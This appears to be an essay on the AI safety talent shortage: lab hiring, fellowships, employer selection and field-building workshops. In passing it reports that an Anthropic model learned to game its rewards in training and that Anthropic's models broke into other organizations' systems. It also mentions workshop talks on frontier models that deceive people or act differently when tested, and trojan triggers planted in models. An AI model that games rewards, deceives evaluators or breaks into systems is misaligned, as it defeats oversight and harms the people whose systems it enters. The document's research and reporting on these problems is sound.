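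By the strict count, the three labs employed about one in seven of the field's technical workers. Using Glass.ai's figure of 373 for the labs, alongside the roughly 515 people the strict count found elsewhere, raises the labs' share to about 42%. That share is too high because it uses a broad definition for the labs and a narrow one for everyone else, though the exaggeration would be smaller if the labs are right that 373 is too low.

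Neither count shows how many people are experienced. Even if all 373 were experienced practitioners, they would make up little more than 1% of a pool of 30,000, so lab safety jobs can't explain why the other 99% don't apply to nonprofits. But most people in that pool have never seriously considered safety work. The labs' hires have considered it and passed a demanding selection process, so they are the people nonprofits would most like to hire. Suppose half of the 373 are experienced and a fifth of those would otherwise have worked for a safety organization. That would be about 37 people, enough to staff another organization the size of METR.

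### Moving 150 engineers without hiring anyone

Labs can also staff safety-related work by reassigning experienced employees. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen security, because the company's newest models had become attractive to thieves and its staff were using many autonomous agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

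The 150 engineers outnumber all the safety staff Glass.ai had found at Anthropic a month earlier, and are more than four times as many as METR's whole team. None of them had to apply for a job, give up equity, or decide whether they were the sort of person who works in AI safety. A transfer inside a lab removes nearly everything after the third of the six steps.

But the move was temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer, before Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. Most of the work was closer to ordinary computer security than to alignment. An engineer who spent ten weeks restricting access to servers made a dangerous model less likely to be stolen, but she may not have learned anything that would qualify her to lead alignment research.

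Still, some of the 150 may have found they liked the work. If even ten of them asked to stay, Anthropic would have gained as many experienced people as a small nonprofit employs. Nonprofits can't recruit this way because they have no product engineers to temporarily reassign to safety work.

### The July letter and the people who stayed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

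A copy of the signatures from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, nearly half. OpenAI employed 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total passed 1,200 the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The signatories were asking for less than the letter's warnings might suggest. None of them was asking their own company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Signatories who added comments differed widely in how worried they were. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that the world had to coordinate to slow. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was adding to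 competitive pressure that made catastrophe more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. The 1,134 signatories also include chief executives, recruiters and sales staff, so not all of them are safety researchers.

Even so, the letter makes it hard to argue that doubts about the risk keep experienced people at the labs from applying elsewhere. Several hundred technical staff signed this public warning about their own industry while still employed in it.

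Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed, resigned in September. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Someone so worried and so willing to give up money is close to an ideal candidate for a safety nonprofit, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

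Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This belief could equally be a reason to leave or to stay, because if the company is going to build such a system with or without a plan, the head of its alignment research may be the person best placed to find one. Coxon said that colleagues continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

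People have moved between labs and other organizations in both directions. Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy, signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, quit in February 2026, writing of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. No one is known to have counted how many concerned lab employees leave, or where they go. The letter gives the names and employers of 867 people, so anyone could fairly easily check in July 2027 how many had moved to a safety organization. The visible cases suggest that most concerned staff stay, and that those who leave don't necessarily want another job in AI safety.

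### The dispute over inside and outside work

Whether the labs' pull is a problem depends on where experienced people do more good. If they do more good inside the labs, nonprofits are short of staff because people have taken the more useful jobs.

The main argument for lab work is that a company can use a safety method only if somebody there can build it into the product. For example, Google DeepMind's safety team helped install probes, which read information from a model's internal state, in Gemini to catch misuse. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call this "quite a complex change" because it affected many parts of the company's systems. An outsider could have invented and published the method but not installed it. The team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities because it thought current models were a poor guide to future dangers. It now works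 closely with the people who train Gemini, partly because near-future versions might do AI research.

One critic advises against working at a frontier lab whenever an engineer asks, arguing that most lab safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning the training of ever more powerful models. The critic points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a way to align models but also made chatbots good enough to sell. The critic adds that a company with a visible safety team can reassure its staff and the public while it trains the next model, even if the team has no solution for the dangers that model might bring. The critic also thinks that capabilities researchers could apply published safety methods themselves, and that no lab could stop for long, even if its safety team advised it to. The critic therefore recommends that engineers go to places like METR,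 Apollo Research or Redwood Research.

OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team partly supports this view, since the company advertised its commitment to the team and then repeatedly refused it chips. Anthropic's actions in 2026 count somewhat against it. The company moved people off product work and, in February, discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after finding that the model had learned to game its rewards. It then corrected the training tasks and resumed. This set the company back far less than stopping would have, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its safety researchers asked for a much longer delay.

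One person who debated the critic's argument suggested that if labs have a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, someone who raised this to 20.01% by joining would have achieved something incredible. Another replied that joining might also speed up AI development and leave nonprofits less time. Suppose the nonprofits have an 80% chance of success, the two efforts are independent, and one success is enough. A gain of 0.01 percentage points at the lab then matters only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it adds 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. A loss at the nonprofits matters in the 80% of cases where the lab fails, so taking the lab job does net harm if it lowers the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.0025 points (0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002).

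The result depends almost entirely on the starting guesses. If the nonprofits had only a 20% chance, like the lab, the job would do net harm only if it lowered their chance by more than 0.01 points, four times the earlier threshold. The assumption that one success is enough is also doubtful. A nonprofit's solution protects nobody unless the labs adopt it, and a solution that one lab keeps to itself doesn't stop another from building something dangerous. If success needs both a discovery outside the labs and competent people inside them to apply it, the two kinds of work support each other, and the useful question is which has the greater shortage of people.

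When Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute in December 2023, he thought that most of the technical safety research he wanted to do was better suited to a lab. In *Reflections on AISI*, an essay he wrote as he prepared to leave the institute, he calls this "a bad take". He still thinks some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the newest models. But lab researchers easily come to see that research as the important part. They share a culture, and Irving suspects some groupthink. As a result, the labs' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies that may not be enough, and independent organizations could try others.

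Irving had a stake in this conclusion because he was recruiting for the institute and about to start a nonprofit. But Farquhar and Shah, who were recruiting for a lab, partly agree. They write that their team often has ideas for projects that gain little from being inside a frontier lab and may be better done elsewhere. The team has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years.

The case for working outside the frontier labs is probably strongest for senior people. Irving wrote on the AI Security Institute's site that he expected to have much more impact there than on a lab's technical safety team, because technical work close to policy was even more short-staffed than the rest of safety, especially in senior researchers. A lab with more than 100 safety staff may already have several people who could do a senior researcher's job nearly as well, while at an organization of ten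 the research may not happen without that person.

However, small safety organizations told yams and colleagues that they had little use for a second person with a vision of their own. A senior researcher whom Irving persuades may therefore find no suitable job to apply for and have to create one. Irving did this himself, and by August 2026, 80,000 Hours was introducing him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization that works on aligning superintelligence.

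## What happens to experienced people who do apply

Low pay, doubts about AI risk and dislike of the community can all keep experienced practitioners from applying. But the obstacle could also be at the sixth step, if organizations reject the experienced people they say they need. Those rejections would reduce later applications too, since a senior engineer who can't get an interview will probably tell her colleagues.

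### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed, what limited their hiring and which skills candidates lacked. John Teichman conducted all the interviews, at labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies that MATS chose from its own knowledge of the field. The results summarize his impressions of the employers' side only, without counting how many people held each view. MATS also has a stake in its conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs, because it runs a large fellowship and was raising money for the next cohort.

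The technical employers' main problem was a lack of senior people to supervise others. One researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so an organization that can afford ten more may have nobody to supervise them. It therefore looks for people who need hardly any supervision and can set their own research direction from the start.

This should favour experienced practitioners, and MATS says that the people who meet this standard are typically senior. The difficulty is how employers recognize them. Employers rely most on having worked with the candidate, or on hearing from a trusted colleague who has, which they told MATS was much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

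### How a strong outsider loses

Suppose an engineer who has spent 12 years on machine learning at a software company, and has led a team of eight, applies to a Berkeley nonprofit. Her best work is in private code, and her referees are managers nobody at the nonprofit has met. She is competing with a 26-year-old who has just finished a fellowship under a researcher the nonprofit knows well.

Alex Altair, who was choosing people for his research team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. When a stranger applied, he said, "now I have to vet you".

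A strong reference from a trusted researcher can make an employer far more confident in a candidate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the employer expects one in five people on its shortlist to do well in the job, which is odds of 1 to 4. A good CV and interview triple the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. The reference then quadruples them to 3 to 1, or 75%. An equally good candidate who interviewed just as well but had no such reference would stay at 43%.

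Even if the engineer is the only candidate left, she may not get the job. Let *V* be the value of a good hire, *C* the harm done by a bad one and *p* the chance that she turns out well. Hiring her is better than leaving the post empty if *pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*). If a bad hire does one and a half times as much harm as a good one does good, the employer needs to be more than 60% sure, and it rejects her. If the harm is only half as large as the good, the threshold drops to about 33%, and the employer should hire her.

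A recruit who struggles takes up senior staff's time, so a bad hire does more harm at an organization with few senior staff. The shortage of supervisors therefore makes employers more reluctant to risk hiring outsiders who could relieve it.

Employers have some reason to distrust written applications. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, another unsigned and apparently internal analysis, compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a coding test were practically unrelated to the ratings. Each cohort had only 37 to 58 people, all of whom had already been accepted, which tends to weaken such relationships. But if applications are anywhere near this uninformative, employers who reject people they don't know on the basis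 of a written application must be turning away some good ones.

### Jobs that labs fill from inside

At the frontier labs, building new safety methods into products seems well suited to experienced engineers. Other staff research the methods. The product work might involve reducing a model's harmful answers without making it less accurate or worse at coding. According to MATS, this takes senior software engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry.

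However, labs fill these jobs largely from their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. Anthropic did this temporarily and on a large scale in 2026, when it transferred 150 product engineers. An outside engineer who has done no safety research may have a better chance if she joins a lab's product team first and asks for a transfer later, though this would not help the nonprofits.

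Demand may be shifting toward experienced applicants. Employers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. Juniors often accept such code, and someone then has to rewrite it. The employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors, the people who set new research directions, to become more valuable within two years, which would help professors with their own research programmes. In late 2025, though, the same employers still strongly preferred Iterators.

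### Eighteen professionals who tried

In 2026, a small team interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter AI safety, and seven people who led organizations in the field or helped them recruit. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience, in areas including technology, law, government, healthcare and education. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change.

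The team did not report how many of the 18 had worked in machine learning. The careers it describes in any detail are mostly in product management, policy and government, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about machine-learning practitioners. Most of the 18 also came forward after reading the team's earlier article about hiring problems in the field, and that article probably attracted people with complaints.

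One experienced applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organization's leaders and a work trial. The applicant would have expected less for a higher-level job in another industry. Another applicant reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer wasn't familiar with their earlier submission.

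Much of the difficulty was working out what employers wanted. Nine candidates didn't know which parts of their experience mattered, and three organizations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values, such as which events a candidate had attended, that mostly tested familiarity with the community. Someone with ten years in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what sort of project would count.

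Seven of the 18 eventually felt unable to keep trying. Five had put their energy into their own projects, some of which may well be useful but don't fill the organizations' vacancies.

The employers had a reasonable defence. One had received 670 applications for a single post. Another regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, so even a perfect process would have rejected most of them. Some applicants had tailored their CVs so closely to the advert that they couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. At one organization, candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

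A machine-learning engineer would probably have an easier time than most of the 18, though she would still lack a trusted reference. Interviewers at a technical organization know her subject and can test her on it, while several of the 18 faced interviewers who were still learning how to assess their profession.

### From "apply today" to too many good applicants

Employers used to sound much more welcoming. In November 2021, Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that anyone who could make a substantial contribution to a major machine-learning library should apply, because the major safety labs wanted to interview them "today". He said that applicants didn't need a background in safety, and that every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining the field. The company would even be interested in engineers who were sceptical about the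 alignment problem, he wrote.

The replies were less encouraging. Anthropic had rejected one reader five minutes before they replied, though for a research post. An experienced engineer who was raising a child could only work part-time and remotely, but Anthropic required in-person work.

Two years later, the founder who expected people at technology companies to leave for salaried safety jobs argued that the field needed more employers, because the existing ones were rejecting too many good people. The founder guessed that for every place there were two suitable candidates who could contribute within a month, or 20 if the count included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. The founder also thought some fairly junior people in the field could make good mentors, for example because they had managed people elsewhere. These estimates came from intuition, and the founder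 had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

The 2023 account fits 2026 better. Applicants now greatly outnumber places, and a good engineer can't count on an interview. Jones was right about the skills the labs lacked, but he wrote in Anthropic's first year, when it had no large engineering staff. It now has thousands of employees. METR's unfilled posts suggest that employers can have plenty of good applicants and still be short of senior staff, if they would trust few of those applicants to work alone.

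*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* describes how a founder applied to several safety organizations in 2022 and reached the final stages but never got an offer. The founder didn't blame unfair hiring, because each time the person who got the job turned out to be a better fit. After conducting 70 to 100 interviews as an employer, the founder thought it was very hard to pass as a good machine-learning engineer for an hour without being one.

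If that is right, a technical interview is better evidence than was assumed in the invented numbers above, and an outsider needs a reference less. But an hour of questions is better at showing whether someone can code than whether they can choose a good research problem without help. MATS's employers called this second ability research taste and described it as perhaps the most essential and the hardest to develop.

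So employers probably do turn away some experienced people who would have done well, though outsiders can't tell how many.

### Fellowships designed around a summer

A fellowship can give an outsider the reference she lacks, since a safety researcher watches her work for several months. The 123 alumni who answered a MATS survey gave more credit to their new connections and stronger CVs than to new skills. MATS reports that 75% of the fellows who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, though many were presumably already moving into the field.

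Anthropic runs a similar fellowship, which it described as focused on "helping mid-career technical professionals transition" into safety research. The original plan was to take 10 to 15 people for six months. The fellowship now lasts four months, and Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. The company does not appear to have published how many of them were mid-career.

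| | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | Four months |
| Stipend | $6,400 a month | $3,850 a week |
| Total | About $18,000 | About $65,000 |
| What follows | Over 80% of those who apply get an extension of 6 to 12 months | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |

These terms suit students well. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 48% of MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 were still studying for a degree. A student who takes part over the summer may give up little except another internship. MATS (2026) also describes shared housing, game nights and weekend trips, which appeal more to a 24-year-old than to someone with two children at home.

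The engineer from the earlier example, who spends $12,000 a month on a mortgage and two children, would need about $33,000 for the 12 weeks. MATS would pay her about $18,000 and cover her housing in Berkeley or London, but she would still have to pay her mortgage at home. On a salary of $300,000, she would give up about $69,000 in pay. The extension pays $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 a year.

Anthropic's stipend is much better, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, which is what the smaller nonprofit in the pay comparison pays. The greater risk is having no job afterwards. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that the company guarantees nobody a job and that 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer from it. Some of the others found work at other safety organizations. An engineer who resigned to take part and gets no offer has to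 look for a new job, whereas a student still has a degree to finish.

Three months may also be too short for a senior candidate to show what she is best at. Employers told MATS that it often isn't long enough to tell whether someone can do research independently or does good work only under close supervision. The ability to work independently is most of the engineer's advantage over a talented student.

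### How MATS scores an engineer

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used a language model to score applicants on the empirical research track. The total score was 0.50*Rm* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*, where *R* is research skill, *T* technical skill and *S* soft skills. The multiplier *m* was 1 if the applicant's experience closely matched the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Half of the technical score came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics.

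Suppose each skill is scored out of ten. A student with direct experience gets 8 for research, 6 for machine-learning engineering, 5 for software, 8 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills, for a total of about 7.2. The engineer gets 7 for research, 10 for both kinds of engineering, 7 for mathematics and 9 for soft skills. Her total is 6.7 if MATS classes her experience as distant, but 7.6, higher than the student's, if it classes it as adjacent. Her place could therefore depend on whether MATS considers 12 years of industrial machine learning adjacent to safety research.

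Engineering skill didn't seem to help much at the next stage either, when mentors chose among the remaining applicants. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that a higher score for machine-learning engineering did not improve an applicant's chance of making a mentor's ranked list. This varied by subject, and mentors working on AI control and oversight did value software engineering. The analysis covers people who had already passed the first cut, so most of them were probably competent engineers.

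*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a similar experience with an earlier cohort, in which mentors were most interested in two research projects and asked little about software engineering. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd explains why applicants need, for practical purposes, some tangible research output to get in.

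This is reasonable for a research fellowship, but it means that an engineer may have to do a safety project in her spare time before she can enter a programme meant to introduce her to safety research. The founder who ran the interviews thought such a project was well worth doing, because an employer could judge a candidate with three months of public interpretability work far more accurately than an equally qualified candidate with only good ideas. An engineer also doesn't need to know anyone to do a public project, as she would to get a reference.

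### Shorter trials and shared references

Some employers suggested to MATS four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. An engineer might be able to do one of these trials without resigning if she could save up her holiday or take unpaid leave. A trial of a few days, like METR's, is easier to fit in but shows less about how she would run a project.

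Employers also wanted fellowship mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make references easier to compare but increase fellows' advantage over outsiders, because an industry veteran has no safety mentor to fill in the form.

One professional in the 2026 interviews suggested making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement, without waiting for a better one, as they had seen large technology companies do. This makes sense when leaving a post empty does serious harm, as people who expect dangerous AI within a few years should think it does. But a bad hire does more harm to an organization of ten than to a company of 10,000, which can move a disappointing recruit to another team.

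Another interviewee pointed to the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment, and those who passed could work for any federal agency for two paid years while they and the agency found out whether the job was a good fit. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, and its organizations would have to agree on what the assessment should measure.

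A smaller version might be easier to arrange. A reader of the interviews proposed joint recruitment and shared lists of people who had already qualified. If an employer has 20 strong candidates for one post, it could ask the unsuccessful finalists for permission to pass their test results to other organizations. An engineer who came second at METR would then have an assessment from people other safety employers trust, which she lacked when she applied. The main difficulty is that an organization with several vacancies may prefer to keep its best runners-up.

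## Safety courses and workshops at machine-learning conferences

Better hiring can help only people who apply, whereas field-building (bringing people into a research field through courses, workshops, advice or grants) can reach practitioners earlier, while they are still deciding whether AI safety is relevant to them.

Two organizations have done much of this for groups of researchers. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, has run courses and conference socials and offered prizes. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, runs the Alignment Workshops.

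An organizer can report that participants enjoyed an event, intend to work on safety, changed their research topics, or changed jobs. Only job changes fill vacancies at safety organizations, and neither organizer is known to have published a count of them.

### Safety as ordinary machine learning

The Center's course, Introduction to ML Safety, presents the subject mainly as a set of research problems. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, recorded the lectures. The Center divides the field into four areas:

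- Robustness means that a system keeps working under attack or in unusual conditions. For example, a vision system that recognizes a stop sign on a clear day should also recognize it in a blizzard.
- Monitoring means detecting misuse and finding things a model can do that nobody knew about. One such problem is the trojan, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model to make it misbehave on cue.
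- Alignment means building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider dangers in how people handle AI, such as cyberattacks.

A specialist in detecting unusual data could find her own subject on this list, under "monitoring", and see that the work fits her skills before anyone had persuaded her that a catastrophe was likely. Many of the conference authors had asked Gates for a concrete problem of this kind.

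A researcher may recognize so much of her own work in the course that she carries on as before. By the course's definition, someone who makes image classifiers harder to fool has been doing safety research for years. The course makes this response less likely by emphasizing long-term, high-consequence risks and covering ways that future systems could threaten human existence.

The Center ran the course online at least twice in 2023, in the spring and from 12 June to 14 August, according to Oliver Z's posts announcing both. The spring post invited readers to "skill up in ML for AI safety". That suits people who already care about safety and need to learn machine learning, rather than experienced practitioners, who need an introduction to safety.

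### A summer course for undergraduates

The material first reached a large audience in the summer of 2022, when the Center paid students to work through it. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* announced nine weeks of lectures and assignments to prepare undergraduates for later safety research. More than 450 people applied, and the Center admitted just over 100. The stipend was $4,500, and the programme cost about $330,000.

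Woodside, who managed the programme, reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Many hadn't believed the Center's warning that the course would take 30 to 40 hours a week. Woodside also suspected 19 students of plagiarism.

About 85% of the graduates were still undergraduates that autumn, and half were in their first or second year. The timetable was designed for them. It began with two weeks on machine learning and three on deep learning, which an experienced practitioner would have found elementary. Safety came only in the sixth week, and students spent about two weeks on it instead of the planned three because the deep learning section was so hard. The course also took 30 hours a week, which an engineer with a job could hardly have spared.

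Of the graduates, 90% had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and 66% had already read a book on AI safety. This isn't surprising, since the Center had advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong and through effective altruism groups.

The Center surveyed graduates anonymously about their satisfaction and intentions, and all of them responded because their final payment depended on it. Forty-four of the 63 thought AI safety was a more important problem than they had before the course, and one thought it was less important. Woodside concluded that many were trying to enter the field and had become more confident in that choice. However, the survey excluded dropouts and couldn't show what the graduates would have done without the course. The Center planned to survey them again the following spring, but no results are known.

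The Center later discontinued the summer programme and relied on the online course, which it expected to be better value. The programme cost about $5,200 per graduate, far less than a single researcher's salary. But even a student who went straight into research would have needed several more years to become the kind of person METR can't find.

### $100,000 in prizes at NeurIPS

A conference workshop is a better place to find experienced people. The Center's organizers announced their workshop in *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* and believed it was the first at a leading machine-learning conference to emphasize and openly discuss existential risk. They offered $50,000 for the best papers on any of the Center's subjects and another $50,000 for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. To win any of the second $50,000, researchers had to engage with existing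 arguments about the risk or with strategies for reducing it.

The second set of prizes was a clever way to reach researchers who would otherwise carry on as before. They could submit the papers they were already writing, but to compete for the extra money they had to read the arguments and add an analysis, typically in an appendix.

An appendix takes much less effort than a new line of research. The Center's staff didn't expect the papers to be much more relevant to safety than what the researchers would have written anyway, but they hoped for a small shift in what those researchers did later. The Center is not known to have checked whether this happened.

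The Center also supported a trojan-detection competition alongside the same conference and has helped organize socials on ML safety. In 2023, roughly 300 researchers attended each of the socials at ICML and NeurIPS, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28*.

Academics who want to do more than attend courses and workshops can apply for computing power. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* reports that the Center's compute cluster supported 77 safety papers in 2024. Papers are better evidence of research than attendance is, although some of these would presumably have appeared without the Center's help. The Center also launched an online course that year, which had 240 participants.

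### Estimating the value of a social

The Center tried to estimate how much its events had changed research by commissioning models that express each programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models hard to fool.

| Programme | Cost | Estimated research years gained |
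|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 |
| Trojan detection competition | $65,000 | 26 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 |

Suppose an event leads a researcher to spend an extra 1% of her time on adversarial robustness, instead of on something irrelevant to safety, for the next 60 years. That adds 0.6 research years. But the modellers treated research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, because people who enter a small field early can influence its direction. With that discount, 60 years count as only about five (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … ≈ 5), so her contribution falls to about 0.05 research years. A hundred such researchers would still add about five research years together.

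The discount also favours experienced people over students. If a student starts research in six years, her first year counts for 26% as much as a year of work done now (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). This is a good argument for outreach to practitioners, particularly for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

The totals are much less convincing. The social supposedly added nearly half a research year per guest, and the staff counted anyone who stayed more than five minutes as a guest. One reader who checked the code found this surprising. The workshop's total is more than four times what the modellers expected from paying an exceptionally able scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year.

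These large totals come from multiplying many small guesses. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains that most of the assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted. The modellers asked staff and other practitioners how they believed people's research had changed, used the answers as estimates, and admitted that this wasn't a robust method. Plausible disagreements about which topics matter could change the results more than a thousandfold.

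The weights also make the models a poor guide to filling vacancies. A professor counts as ten research scientists, and an engineer as a tenth of a research scientist, but a nonprofit that needs somebody to run experiments might rank the engineer above the professor.

### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI's series began in San Francisco in 2023 and has since been held in New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore, San Diego, London and Seoul. Most of these cities were hosting NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR at about the same time, so researchers travelling to the conference could attend by arriving a little early.

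| Workshop | Date | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2025 | Over 150 |
| San Diego | Late 2025, just before NeurIPS | Over 300 |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | More than 200 |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | Not known |

These attendance figures come from FAR.AI's own pages, *FAR.AI Staff*, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) and *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. The Seoul meeting is the latest listed in *Past Events*. The cost of the workshops is not publicly known.

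The programmes are much like those of a small scientific conference. Speakers in San Diego discussed evidence that frontier models already deceive people and behave differently when tested. They also covered safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do. The London sessions included interpretability and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check.

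Much of a workshop's value may come from conversations between talks. *My First AI Safety Workshop* describes a London event with an app that listed everyone attending and let them book meetings with each other. The guest who wrote it used the app and had three or four one-to-one meetings a day, along with many more conversations over coffee and meals.

The same guest was on ERA:AI, a ten-week research fellowship in Cambridge, and reports that FAR.AI invited only about 15% of the fellows who applied to attend, or about four that the guest knew of. This shows that the organizers turn away many promising juniors, but not that they give the places to senior people from outside the field.

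*London Alignment Workshop* describes the series as bringing together top machine-learning researchers and practitioners from industry, academia and government. FAR.AI is not known to publish what share of them are senior, or how many already worked on safety before attending. It also runs smaller meetings on single subjects. In May 2026, it and the Center held one on secure and verifiable AI alongside a major computer security conference in San Francisco. That meeting may have reached specialists who would never attend an event about alignment.

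### Students and people already interested

Critics can argue that open courses mostly reach students and that workshops mostly reach people who are already interested. The summer course fits the first criticism almost exactly. The second is harder to check, but a researcher who gives up a day or two before a busy conference to talk about alignment has probably thought about it before.

In the earlier illustration, half of the people who reach each step get past it, so one in 32 applies for a safety job. Suppose a workshop takes 300 researchers who have never considered AI safety and gets all of them past the first three steps, so that they know the field, take the risk seriously and see work that fits. They still have to accept the terms and apply, so a quarter of them, or 75 people, apply. Without the workshop, about nine would have applied. If all 300 had already passed those three steps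 before they arrived, 75 would still apply, but the workshop would have added nobody. An organizer who counted applications afterwards couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The organizers have a partial reply. The Center's models imply that an event can be worthwhile without converting anybody, because a tiny change in the work of many established researchers could be worth more than a few career changes. FAR.AI says it aims to deepen understanding of the risks from artificial general intelligence and explore ways to reduce them, and inviting people who already worry about those risks can serve that aim. A professor whose colleagues don't share her interest may need such a meeting more than a sceptic does.

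People interested in AI safety may also need encouragement before they apply. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* noticed that the career stories in it often credited personal encouragement to work on something specific, often given at workshops and other in-person events. This evidence is limited, because the reader works in field-building and the stories leave out people who attended a workshop but stayed in their old jobs. Still, encouragement from a respected researcher could plausibly turn a vague intention into an application.

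These replies support the workshops as a way to improve research, but they don't show that the workshops relieve the staff shortage. FAR.AI is best placed to find out, because it has lists of both the people it invited and those it turned away. It could compare the papers and employers of guests with those of applicants who narrowly missed an invitation, two years before and two years after the workshop. The Center's modellers recommended a similar comparison of research records. The groups would have to be fairly large, because even with 300 people in each, a difference between 5% of guests and 2% of the others taking safety jobs would be only just distinguishable from chance.

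Courses and workshops can do little about the terms of a job. They don't make up for millions of dollars in lost equity or resolve an attendee's worries about short grants. A workshop might help a little with hiring, since employers prefer people they know. But a half-hour meeting is more likely to get an attendee an interview than to replace the months of shared work that employers trust most.

### Paid placements for established people

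Some newer programmes offer established practitioners a salary and time to do safety research, so they change the terms of the work as well as the hiring process. The clearest example is the MATS Residency, announced in August 2026. It lasts six to 24 months and accepts up to 30 people a year, who pursue their own research agendas largely independently.

One of its three tracks, called Bridge, is for people with research experience in another field who need time to build a record in AI safety. MATS says this includes machine-learning professors and senior industry researchers, and suggests that an academic could come on sabbatical. A second track offers two-year staff research posts, and the third is for people founding an organization or starting a new research agenda.

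MATS also says that many of its strongest candidates have done their best work in confidence or never published it. This should help the engineer from the earlier example, whose best work is in private code. She would still need research experience to be eligible for the Bridge track.

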